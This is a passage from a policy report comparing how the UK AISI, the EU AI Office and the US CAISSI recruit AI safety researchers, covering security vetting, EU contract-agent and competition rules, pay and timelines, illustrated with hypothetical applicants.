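| C | 1 | 26 October 2027 | 4 January 2036 |

C waits 390 days for SC, with 365 to complete the second year of residence and 25 for the checks. The Turing contract for infrastructure work lasts 12 months, so if it started on the day of the offer, it would end before C was cleared. C waits more than nine years for DV. At either level, the person with no degree could start first and the person with the PhD last, the reverse of the order an education requirement would produce.

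These dates are optimistic, because the targets allow 15% of cases to run over and a department may add its own stage. If the 38 days at the nuclear regulator were typical, A would have a DV decision in mid-February 2027. C might not have to wait the full two years, because the residence requirement is not absolute and a department may appoint somebody conditionally after assessing the risk. C could then begin on unclassified work, but might later lose the post. UKSV advises candidates not to leave a job until the sponsor confirms the clearance and a start date, so C would be taking a real risk, especially if C's visa depends on the current employer.

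C would be worse off seeking a Secret clearance in Washington. US law generally requires five years as a permanent resident before a person can apply for citizenship, and years on a temporary work visa do not count. The 156-day investigation would come after C became a citizen.

### The case for vetting

AISI's staff get access to several companies' models before release. Anyone who leaked a test result showing that a new model can find software flaws, or help with a biological weapon, could give attackers a head start on the people trying to prevent the harm. The Turing's hacking team aims to develop techniques before criminals or hostile states use them. Uncleared staff also cannot read secret intelligence on who is attempting such attacks, so a safety institute with no cleared staff would have to judge threats largely from public information.

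The argument depends on whether vetting finds the people who would do harm. The Cabinet Office describes the checks as a snapshot, and UKSV accepts that a clearance does not guarantee future reliability. Vetting probably deters some people and catches obvious problems such as hidden debts or a false work history, but the public cannot measure how often.

Vetting also makes more sense for access to classified threat reports, and to test results that only the government holds, than for access to unreleased models. Many AI company employees can use the same models without government clearance, so vetting a government tester closes only one of many routes for a leak. This supports the practice of setting clearance post by post instead of vetting everybody who works on AI safety.

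### The cost to an international field

Vetting partly undoes the advantage of AISI's wide nationality rule for technical posts. An employer can bring in a foreign researcher for an unvetted post, but usually cannot give them SC work for two years. DV is out of reach for most immigrants early in their careers. Berg and colleagues found that most alignment researchers in their survey were under 30, and an immigrant aged 29 would need to have arrived by 19 to have ten years' residence. Nobody has published a count of the candidates British AI employers lose this way, and a count would miss people who see the requirement and never apply.

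Refusals are even harder to study. The Cabinet Office rejected a freedom of information request about vetting applications and outcomes, and the Information Commissioner upheld that decision on national security grounds in ICO's *Decision notice* (2025). In April 2026 an MP asked how many DV applicants in 2025 had been approved, approved with conditions, or refused. According to Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office* (2026), Jarvis withheld the numbers because they could reveal the size of the sensitive workforce and the thresholds for clearance.

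No official breakdown of refusals by ethnicity or nationality appears to be public, so outsiders cannot check the suspicion that some groups are refused more often. The nuclear regulator disclosed that between April 2013 and April 2024 it notified 25 people that it intended to refuse them DV, eight of them in the last year. These figures don't settle the question, because they don't include the number of applicants or anything about who the 25 were. The refusal rate for each group would reveal much less about the workforce than the total number of clearances would, and it would let Parliament check UKSV's assurance that personal and cultural bias does not affect decisions.

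Officials can also go against vetting advice. UKSV recommended against clearing Peter Mandelson, the former ambassador to Washington, but the Foreign Office gave him DV anyway, as Paul reported in *Redactions to Mandelson files ‘too broad’, says watchdog*. Reuters' *UK's Starmer orders review into security concerns from Mandelson's time in office* (2026) reports that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, widened a review to cover how officials make all vetting decisions. A department could in principle do the same for a scientist it badly needs, but a junior researcher is unlikely to have anyone senior arguing for them. Departments also keep secret how often they make exceptions. UK Parliament's *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2026) records that when an MP asked how many people without the necessary clearance had received exemptions at the Foreign Office in 2025, the minister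 declined to comment.

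## The EU AI Office: fixed-term contracts through calls for interest

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and supervises the companies that build general-purpose AI models. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to demand information from these companies, order corrections and impose fines. AISI has no comparable law to enforce.

The Office needs people who can test models as well as AISI's researchers can, but it recruits them under staff rules written for all the EU institutions. Candidates must have a minimum level of education, meet a citizenship condition and pass a reasoning test. The technology specialists it hires start on one-year contracts and must normally leave after six years.

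### Officials, temporary agents and contract agents

Permanent officials usually enter the Commission through open competitions, exams run by the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO). Kiorri and Yilmaz (2026), in *The EU offers about €6,000 a month and a lifelong job*, expected 50,000 to 60,000 candidates for 1,490 places on one reserve list. The AI Office can hire temporary agents or contract agents without going through these competitions.

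A temporary agent fills a post on the EU budget's official list of posts for a set period. A contract agent has no listed post and goes through a lighter selection process. Contract agents fall into four function groups, from FG I for manual work to FG IV for advisory and technical work.

The staff law, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, places FG IV staff under the supervision of officials or temporary agents. A contract agent may therefore be the office's leading expert on testing AI models and still formally work under someone else. After three years, contract agents may enter internal competitions for permanent posts, but they can make up no more than 5% of that year's appointments to the staff categories they are joining.

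### The July 2026 call

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) announced about 40 contract posts for 2027, mainly in the two units that enforce the AI Act, one for regulation and compliance and one for AI safety. The call closed on 8 September. Contracts last one year at first and can be extended to a total of six years. The posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget, and the Commission reserved the right to postpone or stop recruitment.

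The Commission wanted technology specialists, legal officers and operations specialists in FG IV, and paralegals in FG III. It divided the technology profile into ten specialisms. The one for AI safety covers model evaluation, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), alignment and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Another covers particular risks, including loss of control. Most people who have completed a safety fellowship would have worked on something in these lists.

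Every applicant had to be an EU citizen with full civic rights, have met any military-service obligations and be able to supply character references. They also had to know two official EU languages. EPSO's *Call for Expression of Interest for Contract Staff* (2026) requires C1 (advanced) in one and B2 (upper intermediate) in the other, which must be English, French or German.

### From form to interview

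Applicants had to fill in the AI Office's own form and also have an entry in CAST, EPSO's register and tests for contract agents. CAST has no profile for AI, so a technology specialist would probably choose information and communication technology or IT security. Candidates must renew their CAST entry at least every six months, or recruiters can no longer see it. An entry made on 1 September 2026 and not renewed would become invisible to recruiters in March 2027, before most of that year's hiring.

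When a post opens, the Office searches its stored forms for what the European Commission calls the "best matches". It may then invite those people to the CAST tests, an interview or both.

The CAST tests measure general reasoning in the candidate's first language and contain nothing about AI. Candidates get 35 minutes for 20 verbal questions, 20 minutes for 10 numerical questions and 10 minutes for 10 abstract questions. To pass, they need 10 out of 20 on the verbal test and 10 out of 20 on the other two combined. According to EPSO, a pass is valid for ten years, and anyone who fails must wait four months before taking a new test at the same level.

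The wait can be longer in practice because there are few sittings. EPSO's *Contract staff selection procedures always open for registration* lists sittings on 6 October and 19 November 2026, with results about four to six weeks later. A candidate who failed in October could not resit until February 2027.

However, the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 16.10.2017 on the general provisions for implementing Article 79(2)* (2017), which still governs contract agents' terms, allows an exception when EPSO cannot organise the tests in time for an urgent hire. The department can then hire through a separate published selection and give the person up to three years to pass.

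The European Commission's *Make a Difference* (2026), a separate notice for one legal officer, describes the rest of the selection process. The Commission contacts only the candidates it chooses for interview. A panel interviews them in English and possibly a second official language. The person it selects must provide diplomas and other evidence, have a medical check and complete nine months' probation.

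This makes the ranking less transparent than at AISI, where a panel may use only the criteria in the advert. The technology profile in the July call has no essential criteria beyond the general conditions. Candidates can apply if they recognise themselves in one of the ten specialisms or bring a complementary mix of skills. That is welcoming to unusual candidates, but it gives rejected ones almost nothing to check the decision against. A person whose form never came up as a "best match" may not know that a decision was made.

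### What education the Office requires

The table compares the education and experience in three AI Office recruitment notices.

| Post | Degree named | Experience required |
|---|---|---|
| Technology specialist, March 2024 | Master's in computing, engineering, science or another relevant field | 1 year in a technical job |
| Team leader, 2025 (temporary agent) | Master's in law | 5 years, including 4 leading or coordinating a team |
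| Technology specialist, July 2026 | None | No minimum number of years |
| Operations specialist, July 2026 | None | No minimum number of years |
| Legal officer, July 2026 | Master's in law, or bachelor's in law | 2 years with a master's, 3 with a bachelor's |
| Paralegal, July 2026 | Post-secondary diploma in a relevant field | 2 years, which may come before the diploma |

The 2024 row comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu, a guide to the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, maintains the site. People with only a bachelor's degree were ineligible that year, however strong their research. Dropping the master's requirement makes a large difference to community-trained researchers, many of whom have no degree beyond a bachelor's.

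The 2026 call still excludes some people with the right skills, because all contract agents must pass CAST for their function group, and CAST applies the minimum education requirement from the staff law. For FG IV, that is "completed university studies of at least three years attested by a diploma" (EUR-Lex). A technology specialist therefore needs a degree even though the profile doesn't mention one. The degree can be in any subject, but it must come from an EU member state or be recognised by one, so someone who studied in the United States may need an extra certificate.

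The law allows one alternative to the degree: "where justified in the interest of the service, professional training of an equivalent level". In principle, this can admit someone who never went to university. For such cases, the 2017 decision requires the hiring authority to set a date from which the person's experience counts towards their grade.

But for FG IV, the clause accepts only professional training, whereas for FG II and FG III the law also accepts "professional experience". The difference looks deliberate, and it means that several years of excellent safety research would not be enough on their own. The training also has to match the level of a three-year degree. A fellowship of a few months would be hard to defend as equivalent, although a long vocational or military qualification might be easier.

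A candidate would also have trouble discovering the alternative. It appears in EPSO's full call, but EPSO's public summary and the notice for the legal officer both give three years of university as the minimum. The hiring department decides which documents are acceptable. A manager at the AI Office would therefore have to find an applicant without a degree, decide that the job justified an exception and persuade the human resources department. No published figures show whether this has ever happened at the Office.

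### Temporary-agent posts

The AI Office uses temporary agents for some senior jobs. The European Commission's *Make a Difference* (2025) advertised for a team leader on technical requirements for AI systems and regulated products. The legal minimum was again a three-year degree, but the notice required at least a master's in law and called a PhD highly desirable.

The Commission first advertised the post internally and to other EU institutions, and notified people who had already passed a competition. These candidates had priority over outside applicants, and the Commission could hire a temporary agent only if none of them was the best fit.

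The post was advertised at grades AD5 to AD12 on the scale for administrators. But an outsider hired as a temporary agent would normally start at AD5, unless a recent or planned competition in the field set another grade. The Commission could raise this to AD6 or AD7, and to AD8 only in very exceptional circumstances. The first contract would run for one to three years and could be extended once by up to two years, so an outside team leader could stay for at most five years, a year less than the contract agents on the team.

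### Staffing from 2024 to 2026

The Commission hired 27 technology specialists for the Office in two rounds, in March and July 2024, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. They included some strong researchers who joined the safety unit, such as Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. If all 27 started on the usual contracts, they will reach the six-year limit around 2030 and have to leave unless they have won another kind of post.

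By autumn 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year. Its safety unit had no permanent head. AISI, which opened less than a year before the Office, had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical.

In 2026 a Polish member of the European Parliament, Piotr Müller, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reported the reply by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. She said the Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds, particularly cybersecurity. That is fewer than the 160 or so that the plan for 2025 implied. Her answer does not show how many of the safety staff can evaluate a frontier model, since cybersecurity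 is only part of that job.

Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the two enforcement units had 71 people in summer 2026. If the Commission fills all 40 posts in 2027 and nobody leaves, the units will have 111. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that they needed at least 200.

### The lead scientific adviser

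The longest dispute concerned the post of lead scientific adviser. The adviser helps the Office judge general-purpose models and influences whom it hires. Petropoulos and Reddel wrote *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* when the Office was a little over 100 days old and had neither an adviser nor a head of its safety unit. They worried that the Commission would appoint an existing official, and thought it very unlikely that the EU institutions already employed a suitable AI scientist. They compared the Office with the American safety institute, which had quickly recruited Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, as its head of AI safety.

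They also mentioned a suspicion that internal rules might prevent the Commission from recruiting outsiders. The rules for temporary agents may explain this suspicion because they give insiders priority, but they do not exclude outsiders.

Applications for the post closed in December 2024, but it was still vacant in autumn 2025, after the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models had taken effect. By summer 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford and the kind of outside scientist Petropoulos and Reddel wanted. The delay supports their concern about the process, because the post was supposed to attract technical staff and was vacant for much of the time the Office was recruiting its first ones.

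### Why hiring has been slow

Critics most often blame pay. The 2017 decision ties an FG IV contract agent's starting grade to years of experience after the qualifying degree. The table shows the monthly basic salaries in force from July 2025, before allowances and deductions.

| Grade | Experience counted | Basic monthly salary |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Less than 5 years | €4,449 |
| 14 | 5 to 17 years | €5,034 |
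| 16 | 17 years or more | €6,445 |
| 18 | By exception only | €8,250 |

Staff pay EU tax on their salaries instead of national income tax, and many receive allowances for moving country or having children. In the worked examples published with the 2024 call, a specialist who moved to Brussels with two years' experience and a partner but no children would take home about €4,180 a month. More than five years' experience would raise that to €4,670, and having two young children as well would raise it to €6,170.

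Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the salaries would be good in almost any other sector but could not compete for AI experts. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales. But under the 2017 decision, a department can ask to start a contract agent at a higher grade because of labour-market conditions, and the staff law allows this up to grade 18. That would be about €99,000 a year, almost double the normal starting salary but still far below what leading AI companies pay. Neither of the 2026 notices mentions this option.

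Slow hiring is a more convincing explanation for losing candidates who had already decided to accept public-sector pay. Risto Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, said recruitment took several months and people accepted other jobs while they waited. Transformer disclosed that his institute funds its publisher, but the Commission's timetable supports his account. People who applied by 27 March 2024 could expect interviews at any time from late spring to autumn. Those who applied by 8 September 2026 may hear about a post at any point in 2027, so some could wait more than a year.

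The citizenship condition reduces the number of applicants regardless of pay or delays. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said few European citizens had the necessary expertise, and those who did often moved to the United States or to cities such as London and Paris. AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical posts. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025, which could reflect pay, working conditions or a preference for London.

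The Commission has some choice about citizenship. The staff law permits exceptions, and the 2017 decision allows the Commission to open a call to nationals of EU candidate countries and, where the needs of the service justify it, to other non-EU nationals. The July 2026 call was for EU citizens only. There is a reasonable case for that, since staff will investigate large foreign companies on the EU's behalf. But if the Commission cannot find enough qualified EU citizens, it can legally recruit from outside the EU.

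There is less evidence that national balance slows hiring. Baneth doubted that any fixed rule existed and thought the pressure was political. In its notice for the legal officer post, the Commission encouraged applications from 14 under-represented countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Poland, but said it would reserve no posts and would choose on merit. That could discourage an Italian or a Belgian from applying, or influence a close decision, but nobody has shown that it has kept a post empty.

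Funding also limits the size of the Office. Transformer compared AISI's initial £100 million with €46.5 million for the AI Office. Faster recruitment tests and better pay would help fill the 40 posts planned for 2027, but would not create the further 89 that the units would need to reach Voss's figure.

### Applicants A, B and C

Suppose all three are EU citizens, speak the required languages and applied in July 2026.

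Applicant A, who has no degree, would probably not meet the minimum education requirement. The FG IV alternative to a degree is for training, and A's four years of paid safety work count as experience. The paralegal post is in FG III but requires a post-secondary diploma. A could register in CAST for FG III technology work elsewhere in the EU institutions, which requires only a secondary-school diploma and three years' relevant experience. Those three years would be used for eligibility, so only the fourth would count towards A's grade. The basic salary would be €3,476 a month, while AISI's lowest technical level pays £65,000 a year.

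Applicant B's three-year degree meets the minimum requirement in 2026, but B could not have applied in March 2024, when the Office required a master's. The Office would place B in grade 13, because B has three years of research and grade 14 requires five. A paid fellowship might add a few months if the Commission accepted it as in-service training. Unpaid research would not count, and B would need tax returns or similar records for any self-employed research. These rules could hurt people who spent their first years in the field on small grants.

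Applicant C's PhD counts for up to three years of experience, whatever its subject. One year of work brings the total to four, which also puts C at grade 13. But if C took a one-year master's between the first degree and the PhD, the total reaches five, and C starts at grade 14, earning €585 a month more than B. C's lack of safety research would matter only when the Office looked for its "best matches", where B should do better. B could therefore be the Office's first choice and still earn less than C for the same job.

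## EU open competitions for permanent posts, including the 2026 AI competition

Outsiders usually have to pass an EPSO open competition to get a permanent post in the EU institutions rather than a contract limited to six years. On 8 September 2026, the day the AI Office's call for contract staff closed, EPSO opened a competition with 240 places for AI specialists. Successful candidates go on a reserve list, from which the institutions may hire.

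The posts in the 2026 AI competition are at grade AD8, and the exam includes questions about AI, unlike the CAST tests for contract agents. But applicants also need a degree and at least five years of relevant work, which many AI safety researchers don't have.

### The eligibility ladder

EPSO's *Προκήρυξη γενικού διαγωνισμού* (2026), the Greek text of the notice for competition EPSO/AD/430/26, lists four combinations of study and work. Candidates must meet one of them by the application deadline, 13 October 2026.

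| University study | Relevant work after the diploma |
|---|---|
| At least 5 years, in a listed subject | 5 years |
| At least 4 years, in a listed subject | 6 years |
| At least 3 years, in a listed subject | 7 years |
| At least 3 years, in any other subject | 9 years |

The listed subjects are AI, computer science, software engineering, data science, statistics, mathematics, cybersecurity, electrical engineering and six related fields. Graduates in unlisted subjects such as physics, philosophy and psychology can still use the shorter routes if they prove that their degree focused on AI. EPSO accepts an official specialisation, AI courses worth about one semester, or a thesis on AI as proof. Without one of these, a physicist needs nine years of AI work.

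In the AI half of the competition, EPSO does not accept published research or a leading contribution to an official research project as proof. In the cybersecurity half, it also accepts either such a contribution or a peer-reviewed article that the candidate wrote while studying. A physics student who published a good paper on AI safety therefore can't use it as proof in the AI half unless it was also their thesis.

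A master's or PhD in a listed subject satisfies the study condition whatever the person studied before. EPSO attaches this clause to both the route requiring five years of work experience and the one requiring six. Read literally, the clause lets someone with a three-year history degree and a one-year master's in AI qualify with five years of work. But the selection board, the panel that runs the competition, could count this as four years of study and require six years of work, so a historian with five and a half years' experience can't be sure of qualifying.

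Work counts only if it came after the diploma the candidate relies on, so the choice of diploma matters for candidates with two degrees. Suppose somebody finished a four-year computer science degree in 2019, worked on AI for four years, took a one-year master's, and has worked for two years since. They have only two of the five years they need if they rely on the master's, but all six if they rely on the first degree.

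### What counts as a year of work

EPSO's *Notice of open competition* (2026) for AD7 computing specialists contains, in English, the same general rules on experience. The work must be genuine, paid and matched to the duties of the post, and the person must have belonged to an organisation or supplied a service. In the AI field, the duties are building and running AI systems, making sure that an institution's use of AI is lawful and well governed, and making or enforcing AI policy.

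Most AI safety research should fit the duties in the AI competition, which include designing benchmarks to assess the capabilities and risks of AI models and tracking new risks from general-purpose AI. EPSO also states that people do such work in research as well as in business and government. An alignment theorist would find it harder to show that their work fits than someone who tests models.

If more than 75% of the tasks in a job were relevant, the whole period counts. Three-quarters of it counts if 50% to 75% of the tasks were relevant, half if 25% to 50% were, and none if less than 25% were. A software engineer who spent 40% of a four-year job testing AI models would therefore get credit for two years.

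The general rules favour doctoral study over other kinds of research. As with contract agents, a completed doctorate counts as up to three years of experience, even if it was unpaid. Candidates must have held the qualifying diploma before starting the doctorate, so those who rely on the PhD itself as that diploma cannot count the years spent earning it.

Unpaid independent research does not count as professional experience, and the same is true for contract agents. Voluntary work can count if the person had regular hours and received some financial support, such as expenses or insurance. A fellowship with a stipend would probably count as a traineeship for its full length.

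The rules don't mention research grants, which support many community-trained researchers. A grant meets the pay condition, but the researcher must also show that they worked within an organisation or supplied a service. That should be easy if a university or non-profit used the grant to employ them. If a foundation paid them directly to pursue their own ideas, it is doubtful that they could show either.

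Applicants may also have trouble providing the required documents. Employees need contracts or payslips, plus a signed, stamped description of their duties, and the self-employed need invoices or other official papers. A researcher whose small employer has closed may struggle to get these documents. British degrees awarded since January 2021 count as non-EU degrees, so a Dutch researcher who graduated from Oxford in 2022 needs a certificate of equivalence from a member state.

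### The tests and the order of marking

Everyone who applies on time takes all the tests online, with remote supervision. Candidates choose any two of the 24 official EU languages. They take the reasoning tests in the first language, which they must know at C1, and everything else in the second, which they must know at B2 or above. The reasoning tests have the same format and pass marks as those in CAST.

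| Test | Questions | Time | Pass mark | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 40 in all | 65 minutes in all | 10 out of 20 for verbal; 10 out of 20 for numerical and abstract combined | Pass or fail |
| AI knowledge | 30, multiple choice | 40 minutes | 15 out of 30 | Sets the ranking |
| Written task | Based on EU documents | 40 minutes | 5 out of 10 | Pass or fail |

Candidates have 80 seconds per question on the AI test. For the written task, EPSO publishes the background documents beforehand and marks candidates on how well they communicate, not on their knowledge.

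The selection board marks the reasoning tests first, then marks the AI test of everyone who passed them and ranks those candidates by their AI score. It reads the written task and checks the diplomas and work history of only the highest-ranked candidates, normally no more than one and a half times the number of places, which is 360 people for AI. It then goes down the ranking, adding everyone who passed the written task and meets the conditions, until the list has 240 names. If more than 120 of the 360 fail the written task or don't meet the conditions, the list could have fewer than 240 names.

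EPSO checks eligibility last, whereas most employers check it before testing. This saves the board from reading thousands of files, but candidates may spend months preparing before the board finds that they were a few months short of the required experience. Candidates who rank too low never get a decision on their eligibility, so they don't learn whether it is worth applying again.

### An invented candidate's score

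Candidate D, a hypothetical applicant, has a five-year computer science degree and six years of work testing AI models. D scores 13 out of 20 for verbal reasoning, 4 out of 10 for numerical and 7 out of 10 for abstract. The weak numerical score does no harm, because the numerical and abstract scores add up to 11 and their combined pass mark is 10. D then scores 24 out of 30 on AI and 6 out of 10 on the written task.

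Suppose 190 candidates scored more than 24 on the AI test and 60, including D, scored exactly 24. All 250 are among the top 360, so the board checks them. If 50 of them fail the written task or lack the experience, 200 names go on the list, including D's. The board moves on to the 70 people who scored 23. If 55 of them qualify, the list reaches 240 partway through the group. EPSO adds everyone who ties for the last place, so the list closes with 255 names.

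With 22 on the AI test, D would have missed the list, and higher marks in the other tests would not have helped. D could easily lose those two marks through bad luck. If D has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, and the questions are independent, D's average score is 24 with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so D would score 22 or less about one time in four. A longer test would reduce the effect of luck.

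Candidates have three days after the test to challenge a badly written question, and the board can cancel it and redistribute its points among the other questions. They cannot ask the board to review their multiple-choice results. They can make an administrative complaint to EPSO's director if they think EPSO broke the rules, and they can go to the EU's General Court.

### The odds in three competitions

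EPSO also ran competitions for graduates and for computing specialists in 2026. Their odds differed greatly.

| | AD5 graduates | AD7 data science | AD8 AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 1,490 | 184 | 240 |
| Applicants | 174,727 | 1,929 | No figure in late September |
| Places per 100 applicants | 0.85 | 9.5 | Unknown |
| Education | Any degree of 3 years or more | Any degree of 3 years or more | Any degree of 3 years or more |
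| Relevant work | None | 5 to 8 years | 5 to 9 years |

EPSO's *Notice of open competition* (2026) opened the competition for AD5, the entry grade for administrators, to graduates in any subject. EPSO had not held such a competition since 2019, when 22,644 people took part, according to Antena 3's *Examenul ca să intri în ”Bula de la Bruxelles* (2026). The 2026 total was nearly eight times as high, and about three times what Kiorri and Yilmaz had expected.

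EPSO had planned to give every applicant all the tests, as in the AI competition, but changed the rules because of the number of applicants. Under its *Notice amending the notice of open competition* (2026), issued on 30 June, candidates take the reasoning tests first, and EPSO invites only those who pass to take the rest. EPSO therefore has to organise far fewer tests in the second stage, but candidates wait longer for a result.

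A data science applicant was about 11 times as likely to succeed as a graduate applicant, mainly because the experience rule had already kept most people out. The data science competition has the same format as the AI competition, with a 30-question field test that sets the ranking. The main difference in eligibility is that data science applicants with degrees in unlisted subjects needed eight years of work experience, one fewer than AI applicants.

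EPSO's *Apply for the ICT competition (AD8)* (2026), the web page for the AI and cybersecurity fields, gave no applicant numbers in late September, two weeks before the deadline. If AI attracted as many applicants per place as data science, about 2,500 people applied. The number could be much higher because AI is more fashionable, or lower because AD8 requires more experience from people with unrelated degrees.

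### Whether the tests find AI safety skill

The AI test probably screens out people who know little about AI. Someone who does not understand how companies train and evaluate a model would struggle to supervise those companies, and a 30-question test is an easy way to check. Every candidate faces the same marking scheme, and a friend on the selection board cannot raise anyone's score. At AISI, by contrast, a sifter must judge whether a blog post is good enough.

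However, AI safety is a small part of the competition. The duties range from cloud services and data pipelines to procurement contracts and staff training. If the questions follow the duties, few will concern dangerous capabilities or loss of control, and a good engineer who has never thought about either could rank above an experienced safety researcher. The format also can't show whether a candidate can design an experiment, find a fault in an evaluation or write reliable code. The experience rule partly makes up for this, but it counts years of work without assessing their quality.

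EPSO's 2026 competitions have no assessment centre and no interview before the reserve list. Stephen Sadler, who passed the graduate competition in 2011, went through both, according to The Brussels Times' *The golden gateway* (2026). He said only 1% to 2% of candidates passed the first tests. He then spent a day at an assessment centre, with a presentation, a written test, a simulated meeting and an interview. He was the only one of the 12 people there that day to succeed.

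Under the new format, the institutions now judge candidates' technical skill. According to EPSO's *data science* (2026), EPSO runs the process up to the reserve list, and the recruiting departments then interview candidates and make job offers. A manager at the AI Office could therefore question a candidate about their research or set a practical task. This division is reasonable as long as good safety researchers get past the 30 questions first.

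Even then, the AI Office is only one possible employer, since any EU institution, body or agency may approach the people on the list. EPSO publishes the names alphabetically, so the list doesn't show recruiters how candidates ranked. Successful candidates may be given any of the advertised duties, so a specialist in AI deception could be offered a job running an internal chatbot. A place on the list does not guarantee a job.

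### The dispute over national balance

The graduate competition has revived an argument about which countries EU officials come from. Of the 174,727 applicants, 79,343 (45.4%) were from Italy, according to EconoTimes' *Italy Supplies 45.4% of Applicants to EU Graduate Competition* (2026). Italy has about 13% of the EU's population. Spain had 13,789 applicants, Germany 11,699 and France 10,939. The Commission considers 15 of the EU's 27 nationalities under-represented. Euronews' *EPSO* (2026) presented the Italian numbers as a test of balance in EU hiring.

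Applicants are spread unevenly across nationalities and EPSO's scoring formula does not include nationality, so the list will probably be uneven too. If candidates of every nationality succeeded at the same rate, the 1,490 names would include about 677 Italians and 100 Germans, although Germany has many more people than Italy.

There is a good argument for a balance of nationalities, because the Commission writes and enforces law for 27 countries and needs staff who know how each national administration works. Citizens may also trust it less if few of its officials come from their country. The argument against correcting the balance through hiring is that it conflicts with the merit principle, since a stronger Italian candidate could lose a job because too many Italians applied. A 2025 Commission decision allows measures against nationality gaps after an assessment, according to EconoTimes.

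The alphabetical list would make such measures easier, because a department can pass over a high-scoring candidate without explaining why it ignored the ranking. This is also why it is better to tackle the problem before the exam, by persuading more people from under-represented countries to apply, without changing the contest itself.

The AI competition may have a different mix of nationalities, since it requires years of specialised work that new graduates lack. It could still raise the same problem, because the list has only 240 places and a country with few AI specialists might get at most one or two of them. A department under pressure to hire from that country would then have almost no choice of candidates.

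### From notice to job

The 2019 graduate competition took 26 months, from the announcement on 23 May 2019 to the reserve list on 29 July 2021, according to The Brussels Times. The pandemic interrupted it, and EPSO has since moved its tests online, so its length is probably a bad guide to how long future competitions will take. But the 2026 graduate competition has also been slow. EPSO published the notice on 5 February and scheduled the reasoning tests for nine months later, on 9 to 13 November, with a second stage to follow.

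Candidates in the AI competition have until 14 January 2027 to upload proof of their degrees and experience. The selection board needs those documents to check eligibility, so a complete reserve list is unlikely before then. If the competition took as long as the 2019 competition, the list would appear in November 2028.

EPSO lets candidates take the tests in Latvian and Portuguese, for example, but the recruiting departments usually hold the later interviews in English, French or both, according to EPSO's (2026) advert for the graduate competition. Someone who passed in two other languages might therefore reach the reserve list but be unable to get a job from it.

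Specialist reserve lists are valid for three years and graduate lists for one, according to Antena 3. The longer period helps departments that don't have a vacancy when the list comes out. It also means the AI Office could hire somebody in 2030 based on an AI exam from 2026 or 2027. Interviewers would have to check whether the person's knowledge was still current.

These delays help explain why the AI Office began with contract staff. Analysts cited by Antena 3 say the lack of large competitions for permanent staff pushed the institutions towards temporary and contract agents. EPSO still ran specialist competitions, including some for IT experts, during the seven years without a graduate one. The AI Office opened in 2024 and the AI competition in 2026, so the Office could not have recruited its first specialists from the competition's list.

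### A, B and C in both competitions

Assume again that all three are EU citizens and know two official languages well enough. None of them could have entered the AI competition.

| Applicant | Qualifying study | Work required | Work counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | No route without a degree | None |
| B | 3-year degree in computer science | 7 years | 3 years, plus a few months if the fellowship counts |
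| C | 5 years of study before the PhD | 5 years | 4 years: 3 for the PhD and 1 for work |

Applicant A's four years of paid safety work would not count even if A now went to university, because the work came before any diploma. If A started a three-year computer science degree in autumn 2027 and finished in summer 2030, A could first qualify in summer 2037. Unlike the contract-agent rules, the competition notices do not allow equivalent professional training in place of a degree.

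Applicant B is about four years short and could qualify around 2030 by continuing to do paid research. Applicant C is one year short, assuming C took a master's before the PhD. If C went straight from a three-year degree to the PhD, C has four of the seven years required with the first degree, or one of the five required with the PhD. C's lack of safety research makes no difference, as long as the year of work since the PhD was in AI.

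Many real safety researchers are in B's position. Most respondents to Berg and colleagues' survey were young and new to the field. Some may have done other AI work that would count, but few could show five to seven years of it after a degree.

In the graduate competition, B and C were eligible and A was not. It required a three-year degree but no experience. Neither a safety fellowship nor a PhD in machine learning earns any points, so B and C are scored the same way. The numerical and abstract tests are pass-or-fail, and the final score is then weighted 35% for verbal reasoning, 25% for knowledge of the EU, 25% for general digital skills and 15% for the written task.

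Success would give B a permanent post and higher pay. AD5 salaries start at about €6,000 a month, according to Antena 3, while the AI Office would pay B a basic €4,449 as a contract agent. But B's three years of safety research would not help at all in competing with 174,726 other applicants, so B would do better to spend the autumn studying how the EU works.

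## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation: federal grades and degree rules

The American government sorts civilian jobs into numbered occupational series, and the series largely determines whether an applicant needs a degree. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for companies that volunteer them, has advertised similar research jobs under different series. A self-taught researcher could qualify for some of these jobs but not others.

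The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By the end of September 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the president prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI". NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed six teams, none of which was hiring. The adverts compared below show how the center hired under its previous name.

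### Grades, bands and pay

Most white-collar federal employees are paid on the General Schedule, which has 15 grades from GS-1 to GS-15. Education alone qualifies people only for the lower grades. A bachelor's degree normally qualifies someone for GS-5, a master's for GS-9 and a doctorate for GS-11. For higher grades, applicants usually need at least one year of "specialised experience" equivalent to the next grade down.

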